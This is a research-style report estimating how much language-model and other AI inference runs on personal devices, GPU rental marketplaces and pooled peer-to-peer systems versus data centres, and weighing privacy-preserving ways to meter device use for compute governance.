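The estimate depends most on the number of devices, then on how much each one is used, and there is almost no direct evidence about either. A survey that measured the number of daily users to within a factor of two would improve the estimate more than perfect knowledge of cloud traffic would.

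If every input took the value most favourable to local use, personal devices would process about 13% of tokens and do 11% of the computing work. That combination is very unlikely, because a billion devices, most of which would have to be phones, would need to run 8-billion-parameter models that few phones can handle. With 1-billion-parameter models instead, the local share of computing work falls to 1.5%. If every input took its least favourable value, the share would be less than a ten-millionth.

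Averages could hide a small number of very heavy users. An AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, can process far more text than a person chatting. Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. That is 2 trillion a day, twice the total for the 100 million devices in the worked estimate. A laptop writing 25 tokens per second around the clock would produce about 2 million tokens a day, so one million such laptops would also produce twice as much text as those 100 million devices. A survey would therefore need to count everyone who has a local model, identify the heavy users, and ask how long their machines run.

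Even so, heavy use would have to be extremely widespread to make local computing a large part of the total. With the middle values for cloud use, personal devices would do 10% of the computing only if 100 million laptops each ran the 3-billion-parameter model at full speed for about 20 hours a day.

The evidence goes against premise 8, at least for language models and when measured by computing work. Many small deployments do not appear to add up to a significant amount of computing, though they could account for a noticeable share of tokens. Nobody has the usage data to show that the local share is growing, either. If cloud tokens are growing tenfold a year, local tokens must grow even faster to gain share, which personal devices might manage from a low base.

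The total for data centres is also uncertain. At the middle values, cloud language models need only about 1.5 million H100-equivalents running at 10% utilisation, while data centres probably had well over ten times that capacity by late 2026. Training, research, recommendation systems, video generation and idle chips account for some of the difference. The models may also be larger than assumed, or the token total may be too low. Any of these would make the local share of all AI computing smaller than the figures above.

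FLOP also becomes a less reliable way to compare inference as hardware changes. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the ability of the world's AI chips to run agents grew nearly twice as fast as their 8-bit computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold. Faster memory and better links between chips can raise a data centre's token output without a proportional increase in its FLOP/s.

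### AI that does not process text

The estimate covers only language models, but phones, cars and cameras run many other kinds of AI. Within a few minutes, a phone may sharpen a photograph, recognise a face and remove noise from a call, and none of these tasks produces tokens.

These models are often small, but some run all the time. Suppose a security camera analyses 30 frames per second with a model that needs 1 billion operations per frame. It would do about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a day. 100 million such cameras would do 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP a day, almost 90 times as much as all the language models on personal devices at the middle values, and about 1% as much as language models in the cloud. If the cameras' model needed ten times as many operations per frame, they would do about 10% as much as the cloud language models.

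The memory limit is also less severe for images. A vision model can apply the same weights to many parts of a picture, so the chip does more arithmetic for each byte it reads and can use more of its rated speed. Cars may raise the total further, since a car that interprets its surroundings must process images from several cameras at once. Epoch AI leaves car chips out of its count, so its figures don't include this computing.

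A fair comparison would also have to include the images, video and recommendations that data centres process, but no company publishes enough data to estimate those well. Personal devices probably do a very small share of the computing work behind chatbots and agents, but their share of all AI inference could be many times larger. Most of that additional work on devices would be narrow tasks, such as detecting a person at a door, which have little to do with the dangerous capabilities that compute thresholds are meant to catch.

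## Which tasks local models can take over from data centres

Personal devices do very little of the computing behind chatbots and agents today, but that could change if the models they run become good enough to replace cloud services. The capability of these models limits how much AI use could move from the cloud, where companies count it, to devices, where nobody does. It also affects how much the uncounted use matters for safety. A few hundred laptops that can find serious software flaws might pose much more danger than a million that can only tidy up emails.

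In tests, local models can handle most everyday chat requests and many exam-style questions, but they do much worse on tasks with many steps, which use far more computing per request.

### What "Intelligence per Watt" measured

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 local models on eight types of chip, using about a million queries. They count a model as local if it has at most 20 billion active parameters. Every query was single-turn, meaning one question and one answer.

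Half the queries were prompts people had sent to ChatGPT. Nearly all the rest came from a research collection of reasoning questions in subjects such as mathematics and physics, and about 38,500 were multiple-choice exam questions. For the ChatGPT prompts, an AI judge compared each local answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model. The local model succeeded if its answer won or tied. The other questions had reference answers.

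| Year | Best local model | Machine | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Workstation graphics card with 24 GB of memory | 23.2% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Workstation graphics card with 48 GB | 48.7% |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Apple desktop with 128 GB | 71.3% |

Part of the latest rise comes from using a machine with far more memory than most people's computers have. Qwen3-8B, which fits on a good laptop, succeeded on 57.5% of queries, and the 4-billion-parameter version succeeded on about half.

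The 71.3% closely matches the simple average of the model's scores on the four sets of questions, so it is also not a share of real traffic. That average gives the exam questions half the weight, although they make up less than 4% of the queries. On the ChatGPT prompts, gpt-oss-120b succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% on the reasoning questions.

When Saad-Falcon and colleagues took the best local answer to each query, the success rate rose to 88.7%. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that somebody knows in advance which of more than 20 models will answer correctly. Luck also raises the rate, since if 20 models guessed independently on a question with ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time. The same method makes local models look better than cloud models on three of the four sets, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that they chose from over 20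 local models and only three cloud ones.

The figures for reasoning questions are also inconsistent. In the main comparison, at least one local model solved 88.3% of them, but in a breakdown by subject the figure is 63.0%, apparently under the same definition. Using the lower figure would reduce the overall rate to about 83%.

The chat test does little to separate good models from the best. By the same measure, GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, succeeded on 81.9% of the ChatGPT prompts, a lower rate than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Either the judge preferred a certain style or most everyday requests are too easy to reveal a difference. The result is good evidence that local models give acceptable answers to ordinary questions, but not that they match the best cloud models on hard ones. Success rates also varied by subject, from over 93% in creative fields to about 60% in architecture and engineering.

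### Why moving a query can use more electricity

The study takes its name from a measure that divides a model's success rate by the chip's average power draw, in watts, while the model answers. Running the same models, Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip scored 1.4 times as high as Apple's M4 Max, and a chip from SambaNova scored up to 1.78 times as high.

Success per watt doesn't account for how long an answer takes, so it favours slow chips that draw little power. An iPhone 16 Pro scored about seven times as high as the M4 Max with the same small model, but took 37 seconds per query, compared with 3.5 on the M4 Max. Success per joule, which is based on total energy, is a better guide to electricity use. By that measure, the B200 scored 1.6 to 2.3 times as high as the M4 Max.

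Even this comparison understates the data centre's advantage, because each chip handled only one query at a time. When the B200 handled 64 at once, its correct answers per joule rose 11- to 20-fold. Saad-Falcon and colleagues do not combine the two results, but their figures imply that a B200 with that load gives about 28 times as many correct answers per joule as the M4 Max with Qwen3-8B, and 31 times as many with gpt-oss-120b.

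Local use can still save energy if a small model replaces a large one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80.2 million queries in which a program called a router sent each query either to a small local model or to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time cut energy use by 64%, computing work by 62% and cost by 59%, compared with sending everything to the large model. The savings came mainly from using smaller models, so a cloud company could make similar savings by running small models in its own data centre. Those queries would then stay on hardware that governments can measure.

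### Queries that could move and queries that have moved

A success rate shows how many queries a local model could answer. For those queries to move out of data centres, the user must also own a suitable machine, and the user or an app must choose the local model. Suppose local models can answer 80 of every 100 chat requests, a quarter of those 80 come from people with suitable machines, and those people use the local model half the time. Then only 10 of the 100 requests would move. These shares are invented, but the last two affect the result as much as the first, and the study measured neither.

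Local models appear to handle far less work than they could. Personal devices process about 0.1% of language model tokens, according to the middle estimate given earlier, but the best local model can answer most chat requests acceptably.

Some of the same researchers propose tax breaks for companies that shift inference to customers' devices. In *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues estimate that Americans own 70 to 80 million PCs and Macs with AI chips, which they describe as mostly unused for AI. They argue that using these chips would immediately add 30–40% to the country's usable inference capacity. Their proposal is evidence that most of this shift hasn't happened.

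The capacity estimate is also doubtful. Dunnmon and colleagues define chip capacity as the electrical power chips could draw, which is a poor guide to how much text they can produce. Under the memory limit described earlier, 100 million PCs each generating text for one person could use only about 20,000 H100-equivalents, a tiny fraction of what data centres have.

The share of queries that moves to local models can also differ greatly from the share of computing that moves. Suppose a cloud service receives 90 chat requests of 1,000 tokens each and 10 agent tasks of 100,000 tokens each, all on the same model. If 80 of the chats move to laptops, the service loses 80% of its requests but only about 7% of its computing. A regulator who saw the request count fall could wrongly conclude that the data centre was mostly idle.

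Agent tasks are harder to move to local devices. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a small test with 165 assistant tasks that required tools and 80 tasks that required typing commands into a computer. MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model compressed to fit on the 128-gigabyte Apple machine, completed 14.2% of the assistant tasks and 37.5% of the command tasks. On a server with eight H100s, the same model completed 16.4% and 39.7%, in about an eleventh of the time.

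The small difference in accuracy shows that a model loses little when it moves to a personal machine. The test does not show that local models can replace the best cloud agents, because it included no closed models such as GPT-5 and the local model failed most of the tasks. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the test a sanity check because it had only 245 tasks.

### How long consumer hardware takes to catch up

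Another way to measure capability is by how long models on consumer hardware take to match the best model available anywhere. Epoch AI compared leading models with open-weight models that fit on a single gaming graphics card. It drew a trend line through the best scores in each group and measured the average time between the lines. With data up to August 2025, the lag was 6 to 12 months.

OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG that fits on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits per weight, scored 74% in July 2025. By then the best cloud model had reached 87%.

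The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond and 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, which are both sets of exam questions, and 6.3 on an index that combines several tests. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with that warning, since developers can prepare for a fixed set of exam questions more easily than for whatever people choose to ask. But small models were improving faster than the leading models on LM Arena, by 125 points a year compared with 80, so that gap was narrowing.

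In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI concludes that any capability at the frontier is likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". This goes further than the evidence, because the four measures cover only exam questions and people's preferences between answers. A model that catches up on those may still be far behind on a task that takes a day.

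Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, judged in July 2026 that personal hardware lags data-centre hardware by years. Epoch AI's estimate and Brundage's can both be right, because the lag depends on what counts as personal hardware, which task the model must do and how much the user can spend.

How far local models trail the best closed models depends heavily on the hardware they run on. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards (2026), researchers at Epoch AI, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Many of those open-weight models, however, need a server. At the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2026, Ahmad Osman forecast that a model as capable as GLM 5.2, one of the largest open-weight models, would fit on a single RTX 5090 in about 18 months, an estimate he called conservative. If GLM 5.2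 trails the closed frontier by four months, the total lag would be nearly two years. For phones, the investor Tunguz found that a version of Gemma 4 matched GPT-4o's score on a coding benchmark 23 months after GPT-4o's release.

| Smaller model runs on | Test | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hardware, including servers | Epoch AI's capability index | About 4 months | Emberson and Edwards |
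| One gaming card | Exam questions, a combined index and user votes | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI |
| One gaming card | Matching GLM 5.2 in general | About 18 months (forecast) | Osman, at AI Engineer |
| Phone | One coding benchmark | 23 months | Tunguz |

A gaming card is also more powerful than what most consumers own. Epoch AI gave the price of an RTX 5090 as under $2,500, but by June 2026 The AI Bench, a site that compares hardware, put it at $3,500 to $4,300. Most people with a laptop or phone would wait longer for the same capability.

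Tasks that need long answers restrict a device to smaller models, because the context takes up memory. Epoch AI assumed a context of 8,000 tokens, which leaves room on an RTX 5090 for a model of about 40 billion parameters. It notes that some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the memory needed for context from about 6.6 gigabytes to 15. By the same arithmetic, the largest model that fits would then have about 25 billion parameters. An agent that has to keep a long record of its work would need a still smaller model.

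Cost can turn a lag of months into one of years. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, find that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, but also that much of the progress on hard benchmarks required more expensive models. The time until a task becomes affordable is roughly:

years = log(cost now ÷ cost the user can afford) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)

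A home user would wait 1 to 1.4 years for a task that costs ten times what they can afford, and 2 to 2.9 years for one that costs a hundred times what they can afford. The wait could be longer on personal devices, because some of the price falls come from competition between cloud companies and from better data-centre chips, which don't make a laptop faster.

### Phones and laptops in late 2026

*Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026), by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives the most detailed recent results for phones. In August 2026, the company scored 41 compressed models, 33 of which ran on an iPhone 17 Pro. Each model's score was its average on five tests, covering tool use, following instructions, factual knowledge, science and mathematics. Two models with about 3 billion parameters shared the top score of 63 out of 100.

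Some individual scores are high. A version of Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters got 79% on GPQA Diamond. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the leading cloud models, reached the same score in February 2025, a year before the first Qwen3.5 models came out. But no phone model answered more than about 15% of the factual knowledge questions correctly, because a small model can store far fewer facts than a large one.

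The results changed greatly when Artificial Analysis calculated scores with each answer cut off after the number of tokens the phone could write in one minute. Nanbeige4.2-3B, one of the two leaders, fell from 63 to 18 because it writes 14 tokens per second and usually couldn't finish reasoning in time. The reasoning version of Qwen3.5 fell from 61 to 14. The new leader, a model from Liquid AI that activates only about a billion parameters per token, scored 47. This supports Ord's argument that having a model's weights is worth less when good answers require a lot of computation, at least for people who won't wait.

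Even the main test is lenient, because it allows 16,000 tokens of context, while Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* notes that the limit on real phones is often below 4,000. Liquid AI developed and ran the speed tests in which its own models did well, though Artificial Analysis says it independently validated the method.

Evidence on laptops is weaker. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference* lists tests of laptops and workstations as planned for late 2026. Other reviewers mostly measure speed. StorageReview, a hardware-testing site, found that a Dell workstation laptop with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory ran a Llama 3 model at about 115 tokens per second. The site's *Best Desktops for Local AI in 2026* (2026), updated on 25 November, tests desktops with models from 2024 and 2025, such as Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b. Using the same older models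 makes it easier to compare machines, but the results don't show how closely models running on a current laptop match current cloud models.

The mixture-of-experts design has helped laptops with a lot of memory. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that an M4 Max generates only 8 to 12 tokens per second with an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model, because it must read about 40 gigabytes for each token. It generates 40 to 60 tokens per second with gpt-oss-120b, which activates 5.1 billion parameters per token. That model's release raised the top score among models that run on such a laptop from 14 to 33 on Artificial Analysis' general index.

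For chat and exam questions, these results support premise 6, that capabilities which once needed a data centre are moving onto consumer hardware. Premise 1 holds up better on long agent tasks. Small models score near zero on the benchmarks that Artificial Analysis uses for the leading systems, so the most capable agents still depend on large machines. The MiniMax results show that a high-end desktop can do some of this work, but slowly and with frequent failures.

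None of these tests measures whether a local model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Their average success rates are a poor guide to that risk, because most chat requests are harmless and a single success on a dangerous task could matter more than thousands of failures. To judge it, evaluators would need to test the strongest model that fits on a given machine, with its safeguards removed, and give it days rather than a minute to work.

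## How pooled devices and GPU rental marketplaces count their work

Distributed platforms can run a model that is too large for one home computer on hardware that ordinary people own, and they do this in three ways. A volunteer network has a central server that sends tasks to people's computers and collects the results. A marketplace rents out graphics cards (GPUs) that belong to many owners. A peer-to-peer system splits one model across several machines, which pass the calculation from one to the next. Volunteer networks need records to track their tasks, and marketplaces need them to pay suppliers, but a peer-to-peer system can run without anyone keeping a total of the work done.

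### Volunteer networks can count work done at home

Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, shows that a project can count work done on home computers, though it does not run language models. A volunteer's program requests a task from the project's server, runs it and sends back the result, and the server credits the volunteer. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the network's peak at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than the 500 fastest supercomputers of the time combined.

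Outsiders can check quite a lot, because Folding@home publishes totals and some volunteer projects list each machine. Arizona State University's *Top computers* (2026), from a mathematics project, lists each computer's processor, graphics chip, operating system and credit for completed work, though some owners appear only as "Anonymous".

A central count still depends on definitions. *Overall F@H Stats Graph?*, a forum thread from 2012, reproduces a table listing 5.3 million processors, of which only 316,502 were active. A volunteer in another thread, *Statistics (not the usual...)*, understands "active" to cover every machine that returned work in the previous 50 days, so the count includes some that have since stopped and may count others twice. The 2012 table also gives two figures for the network's speed, 3,249 trillion FLOP/s for the operations the chips performed and 5,674 trillion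 after conversion to the operations ordinary PC processors would have needed for the same work.

The server's statistics can also be wrong. *F@H OS Stats* records an overnight jump from 47,344 to 473,938 trillion FLOP/s when the statistics page changed its format. In *What is happening with the Linux client?*, Pande and PlayLoud discuss the opposite error, in which Linux computers appeared to contribute nothing. Pande, the project's director, thought the statistics were under-reporting their work. The project can use its records of returned tasks to look for such mistakes, but nobody has equivalent records for laptops running llama.cpp.

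### What GPU marketplaces record

Marketplaces publish three measures of capacity that are easy to confuse: registered cards, which owners have signed up; available cards, which are online and ready for a customer; and rented cards, which customers are paying for. Only rentals are evidence of use, and they do not show how hard a card worked or whether it ran AI.

| Marketplace and date | Registered | Available | Rented |
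|---|---|---|---|
| Akash, first quarter of 2026 | No separate count | 334 | 84 |
| Akash, 23 June 2026 | No separate count | 249 | 119 |
| io.net, 2026 | 327,000 | About 6,720 | No count |

TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* reports Akash's first-quarter figures from the research firm Messari. indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026) took the June figures from Akash's public data feed. The io.net card counts come from Own Your Mind's *io.net*, a critical review of the company. The categories are easily confused, and the review calls the 327,000 cards "registered" in one passage and "verified" in another.

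Akash records leases and payments on a blockchain that anyone can read, so outsiders can check them much better than a private company's accounts. But the number of leases is a poor guide to the amount of computing. In the first quarter of 2026, new leases rose 27% to 43,540 while lease revenue fell 45% to $253,250, or less than $6 per new lease. An average of 583 leases were active at any time, which implies that the average lease lasted about 29 hours.

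Published utilisation rates also need checking. By Messari's count, customers rented 84 of 334 cards, or 25%, but TokenPost reports 33.7%. Somebody may have divided the 84 rented cards by the 250 idle ones instead of by the total, which gives almost exactly that figure. Akash Network reports average utilisation of 60% for 2025 and more than 1,000 GPUs deployed, which together suggest about 600 rented cards. Messari's figures imply only about 200 in the last quarter of that year. Akash may define its terms differently or have had busier months earlier in the year.

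Akash's ledger does not show what kind of work customers run, and they also use Akash for game servers, blockchain software and websites. Nor does the ledger prove what hardware a provider has. According to an Akash governance proposal reproduced by Polkachu, customers can't reliably tell from the ledger whether a provider is authentic.

io.net keeps most of its records on its own servers, which schedule jobs, test cards and calculate payments. The company reports its earnings, but Own Your Mind notes that nobody has published an independent audit of its revenue or computing hours. Nansen (2025), a crypto research firm, put earnings above $64,000 a day in January 2025. A cumulative total is less useful for judging current use. Knowles (2025), in *Io.net unveils dynamic token model for DePIN AI GPUs*, reported the company's statement that it had handled more than $20 million in leases, a figure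 that can only go up.

Vast.ai and Salad run similar marketplaces but don't record payments on a public ledger. Each company must know how many hours it bills, but outsiders depend on what it publishes.

### Why payment for supply inflates the count

A new marketplace needs cards before it has customers, so many marketplaces pay owners just for keeping cards available. An owner can then earn more by registering more cards, whether or not anyone rents them, and a card that exists only as a database entry costs almost nothing to supply. The company may also welcome a high card count, which helps attract customers and investors. io.net acknowledges in its paper, *The Incentive Dynamic Engine (IDE)*, that most such projects distribute rewards "regardless of network utilization".

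*Block Rewards*, io.net's guide for suppliers, says that to qualify for payment, a card must have been online for five hours and must pass tests of its uptime and computing speed, and its owner must have deposited enough of the company's tokens. The guide does not list having a customer as a condition. Another guide, *Monitor Block Rewards*, explains that io.net never runs the computing test on a rented card, because that would interfere with the customer's job. This exception is sensible because customers would probably complain if the card they were paying for did not exist.

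In April 2024, people registered fake GPUs with io.net, hoping to receive its new token. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* reports that Ahmad Shadid, then chief executive, said about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect. According to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*, io.net had recently shown more than half a million machines, then identified 120,000 as verified, but the lower number was also questioned. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024) reports that active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000 after a security update.

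None of these figures counts the false cards on the network. The company's figure of 1.8 million counts attempts to connect. The fall to 10,000 would overstate the fraud, because honest owners also had to restart and update their software before they could reconnect. But the incident shows that the public total was useless as a measure of capacity. The later figures, 327,000 registered cards and 6,720 available, suggest that registrations remain a poor guide to capacity, though some of the unavailable cards may belong to real owners who left.

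io.net caught some of the false cards by sending them work. IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News* describes the company giving heavy jobs to suspect machines, which could not finish them. Completed jobs are therefore better evidence of capacity than registrations.

io.net's new payment system, announced in December 2025, ties the supply of tokens more closely to revenue. Each hour it sets a total payment for suppliers:

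total payment = active GPUs × (target return + running cost)

This protects owners from swings in the token's price. But the total still rises with the number of active cards, so accurate tests are necessary even when demand is low.

### The speed limit on splitting one model

Peer-to-peer systems let people run models too large for any one of their machines. BLOOM-176B, an open-weight model from 2022, needs over 350 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight. Each machine holds a consecutive group of the model's layers and sends its intermediate results to the next machine. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) found that, for models with more than 50 billion parameters, splitting a model this way can be faster than repeatedly loading layers from a single computer's memory or disk.

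The internet's delays limit the speed. A model needs each token before it can start on the next, so the machines have to work in turn. For a single piece of text:

maximum tokens per second = tokens per pass ÷ (stages × delay between stages)

With eight stages and 50 milliseconds of network delay between them, one pass takes at least 0.4 seconds, including the trip from the last machine back to the first. If each pass produces one token, the system cannot exceed 2.5 tokens per second, even with faster graphics cards, and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes nearly seven minutes.

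| Stages | Delay between stages | Tokens per pass | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 milliseconds | 1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 50 milliseconds | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 50 milliseconds | 3 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 1 millisecond, as on an office network | 1 | 125 |

Speculative decoding, described earlier, can produce several tokens per pass when the main model accepts the small model's guesses.

Delay matters more than the amount of data. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) estimates that each stage sends about 100 kilobytes to the next. Sending that takes about 13 milliseconds at 60 megabits per second, which Epoch AI gives as a typical home upload speed.

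The limit applies to each piece of text separately. While the second machine works on one user's token, the first can work on another's. Eight users could therefore each receive 2.5 tokens per second from the same eight machines, and processing several users' tokens together at each stage would raise the total further. A pool of home computers can do a lot of work if no user needs a quick answer.

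*Petals* (2022) gave early evidence that such pooling works with volunteers' graphics cards. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Petals runs BLOOM-176B at about one step per second, normally producing one token per step. That speed is below the theoretical limit for eight stages, partly because the machines also need time to compute.

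Later systems are faster, but not dramatically. *Parallax* (2025) favours arrangements with fewer stages, since each stage adds a delay. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) reports that Parallax cuts the delay on the slowest 1% of requests by a factor of up to 2.6, compared with other decentralised systems. BloomBee, presented in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, processes up to 1.76 times as many tokens as Petals and a similar system called Helix. Its developers intend it for jobs that can wait, because internet delays are long.

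Of the three arrangements, this one's work is the hardest to count. Petals uses a shared directory to find the machines that hold each part of the model, so an outsider who could read the directory could count machines but not tokens. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) describes a design, tested on Petals, in which the user's program contacts the servers directly. That program handles the whole answer, while each server handles only its own layers. Adding up the servers' logs would therefore count every token several times. If eight machines each logged the same 1,000-token answer, the total would come to 8,000 tokens instead of 1,000.

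### How much computing the platforms add

Pooled platforms appear to account for a very small share of AI computing, and most of them are much easier to count than private devices. In a press release, *io.net to burn up to 12M tokens as network closes $8M deal* (2026), io.net claims up to 4 billion tokens per day through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many AI providers. Javed's *Q1 2026 Report* (2026) gives 1.7 billion per day for Akash. Together, the two figures equal about 0.0013% of Exponential View's estimate for all providers and about 1% of the middle estimate for personal devices. OpenRouter has its own record of these requests, so a regulator could check the companies' claims against it.

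The token counts leave out customers who rent whole cards, but payments give a rough upper limit on that use. If customers rented H100s at $2 an hour, an assumed price, the $64,000 a day that io.net earned in January 2025 would pay for about 1,330 of them. At $0.30 an hour, the same sum would pay for about 8,900 gaming cards, which have less total capacity at the average speed assumed earlier. io.net's earnings have probably changed since, but its largest contract, announced in the June 2026 press release, adds only about $650,000 a month, or about $21,000 a day. The same method works reasonably well for Akash. At $2 an hour, its 119 rented cards would bring in about $5,700 a day, and indiebuidl quotes revenue of about $4,950 a day in May and a projected $7,500 a day in June.

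The two marketplaces add up to about 1,450 H100-equivalents, or 0.009% of the 16 million that data centres were probably running at the end of 2025. Vast.ai, Salad and other marketplaces could add much more, but even a total 100 times as large would be less than 1% of the data-centre figure.

If all 1,450 H100-equivalents on the marketplaces ran language models at 10% utilisation, they would do about eight times as much computing work as the middle estimate for language models on all personal devices. The true figure is lower because customers also rent the cards for other purposes.

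Adding marketplace capacity to the data-centre total would also count some chips twice, because Epoch AI's sales figures already include data-centre chips. Data-centre operators have historically supplied most of Akash's capacity, and Akash began early access for owners of home graphics cards only in February 2026. The uncounted chips are mainly gaming cards, so a useful disclosure would separate rented hours by type of card.

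The small size of these networks supports premise 2, that nobody could gather enough consumer chips to rival a data centre without attracting notice. The largest active training network that Epoch AI found had an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 1/300 that of a leading data centre. A network that recruits strangers also has to advertise, which makes it easier to notice.

Aarne and Petrie doubted that training a very powerful model across home computers would ever be feasible. Epoch AI considers it technically feasible but thinks such networks are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. The networks have been growing faster than the largest training runs, though, at about 20-fold a year compared with fivefold.

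Some of that growth involves inference. In the INTELLECT-2 project, more than 800 machines generated practice answers for training a model, and this inference used four times as much computing as the training machines did. Nobody reads such answers as they appear, so delays between machines matter much less than for a chatbot.

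## Whether device inference can be counted without surveillance

Folding@home can count the work of home computers because its volunteers connect to a central server and want credit for their contributions. People who run a language model on a laptop usually have no reason to report anything. Opponents of metering doubt that governments can count this use in a way that owners would accept. They expect that any meter governments could trust would threaten privacy and security (premise 11), and that monitoring would push people towards tools that outsiders cannot see (premise 12).

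How hard it is to count device inference without surveillance depends on what the count is for. A statistics office that wants to know how many tokens a country's laptops process needs reports from a representative sample of owners, but not their identities. It can correct for wrong reports if it knows how often they occur. An inspector who wants to catch a rule-breaker has to correctly identify a particular device, even though its owner is trying to hide.

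Four methods could supply figures: voluntary panels of metered devices, software reports with privacy protection, meters built into chips, and tests that infer a chip's activity from timing and memory.

### Panels of volunteers

In a panel, volunteers let a researcher meter their devices, much as some households let ratings companies record what they watch on television. The meter could record which models ran and how many tokens they processed. A panel could therefore measure volume, which download counts and network scans cannot, and unlike a survey, it would not depend on people's memories.

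The closest published design, *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), is meant to help chip designers. It is software that owners of graphics chips could choose to run, and it reads performance counters, which record how hard each part of the chip is working. To avoid slowing the chip, it measures only a small sample of the kernels, the short programs that make up an application. If each device measures one kernel in 100, then 1,000 devices running the same application have a better than 99.99% chance of measuring any given kernel at least once.

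Each device encrypts its figures so that a server can add them up without reading them. The chip designer holds the key but receives only the totals. The reports travel through Tor, a network that hides the sender's internet address. These protections depend on the server's operator and the chip designer not secretly cooperating.

McDougall and colleagues took measurements on 32 real chips and ran a simulation of 100,000. In the simulation, the system covered over 99% of applications within eight hours and slowed them by an average of 0.045%. One server could handle the traffic for about $6,000 a year. Cost and speed therefore look like minor obstacles to a panel.

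Penrose's anonymity would be a bigger problem for a statistics office. Each report arrives by a new route, so the office could not tell whether 1,000 reports came from 1,000 devices or from one. It also could not check whether the volunteers resembled the rest of the population. A panel that produced national estimates would have to give up some of this anonymity, at least towards the organisation that recruited the volunteers. It would also need a different meter, because Penrose measures activity inside the chip, not tokens.

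A panel also has to be large enough to include heavy users. Suppose one device in 1,000 generates 2 million tokens a day, about what a laptop can produce running around the clock, and the others average 1,000. The true average is about 3,000. A panel of 1,000 devices has a 37% chance of including no heavy user, which would make its estimate about 1,000. With 10,000 devices, the estimate would typically be within about 20% of the true average.

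### Reports with deliberate errors

Software makers can reach far more devices than a panel can, but many users don't want to send them an accurate record of what they do. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much others can learn from any one person's data. In its local form, each device adds random errors to its report before sending it, so nobody else holds the true report. *An Architecture for Privacy-Preserving Telemetry Scheme* (2025) uses the local form because it protects users better than the central form, in which a server collects true reports and adds errors to the results.

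Randomised response is the simplest example. Suppose a statistics office asks each device whether it ran a language model yesterday. The device answers truthfully with probability 0.75 and otherwise gives the opposite answer. If 10% of devices ran a model, the office can expect this share of "yes" answers:

0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.30

The office knows the probabilities, so it can work backwards. If no device had run a model, 25% would still have said yes. If every device had, 75% would have said yes, a difference of 0.5. The estimate is therefore:

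(0.30 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = 0.10

A single answer reveals little. A yes raises the chance that the device has run a model from 10% to 25%. Researchers measure this protection with ε (epsilon), where a smaller value means more privacy. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the same answer from a device that has run a model and from one that has not, with the larger divided by the smaller. Here the ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, so ε is about 1.1.

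This privacy makes the office's estimate less accurate. With 10,000 devices, the standard error, or typical random error, is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.3 if every device sent its true answer. Reducing it to 0.3 would take about nine times as many devices, which is easy for a company whose software runs on hundreds of millions.

The protection weakens if a device answers the same question many times with a new random error each time. Over 100 days, a daily user's device would answer yes about 75 times and a non-user's about 25 times, so an observer who could link each device's answers could tell the two apart. Designers therefore set a privacy budget that limits how much a device may reveal in total.

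*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes private telemetry for personal computers and office workstations that run AI. The paper argues for moving most inference out of data centres, and the telemetry is one of eight components in its design. The software would report how often models load, how fast they run and how long queries are. It would never record the user's identity or the text of queries and answers. It would collect at least 1,000 reports before sending any, and would stop sending when the privacy budget ran out.

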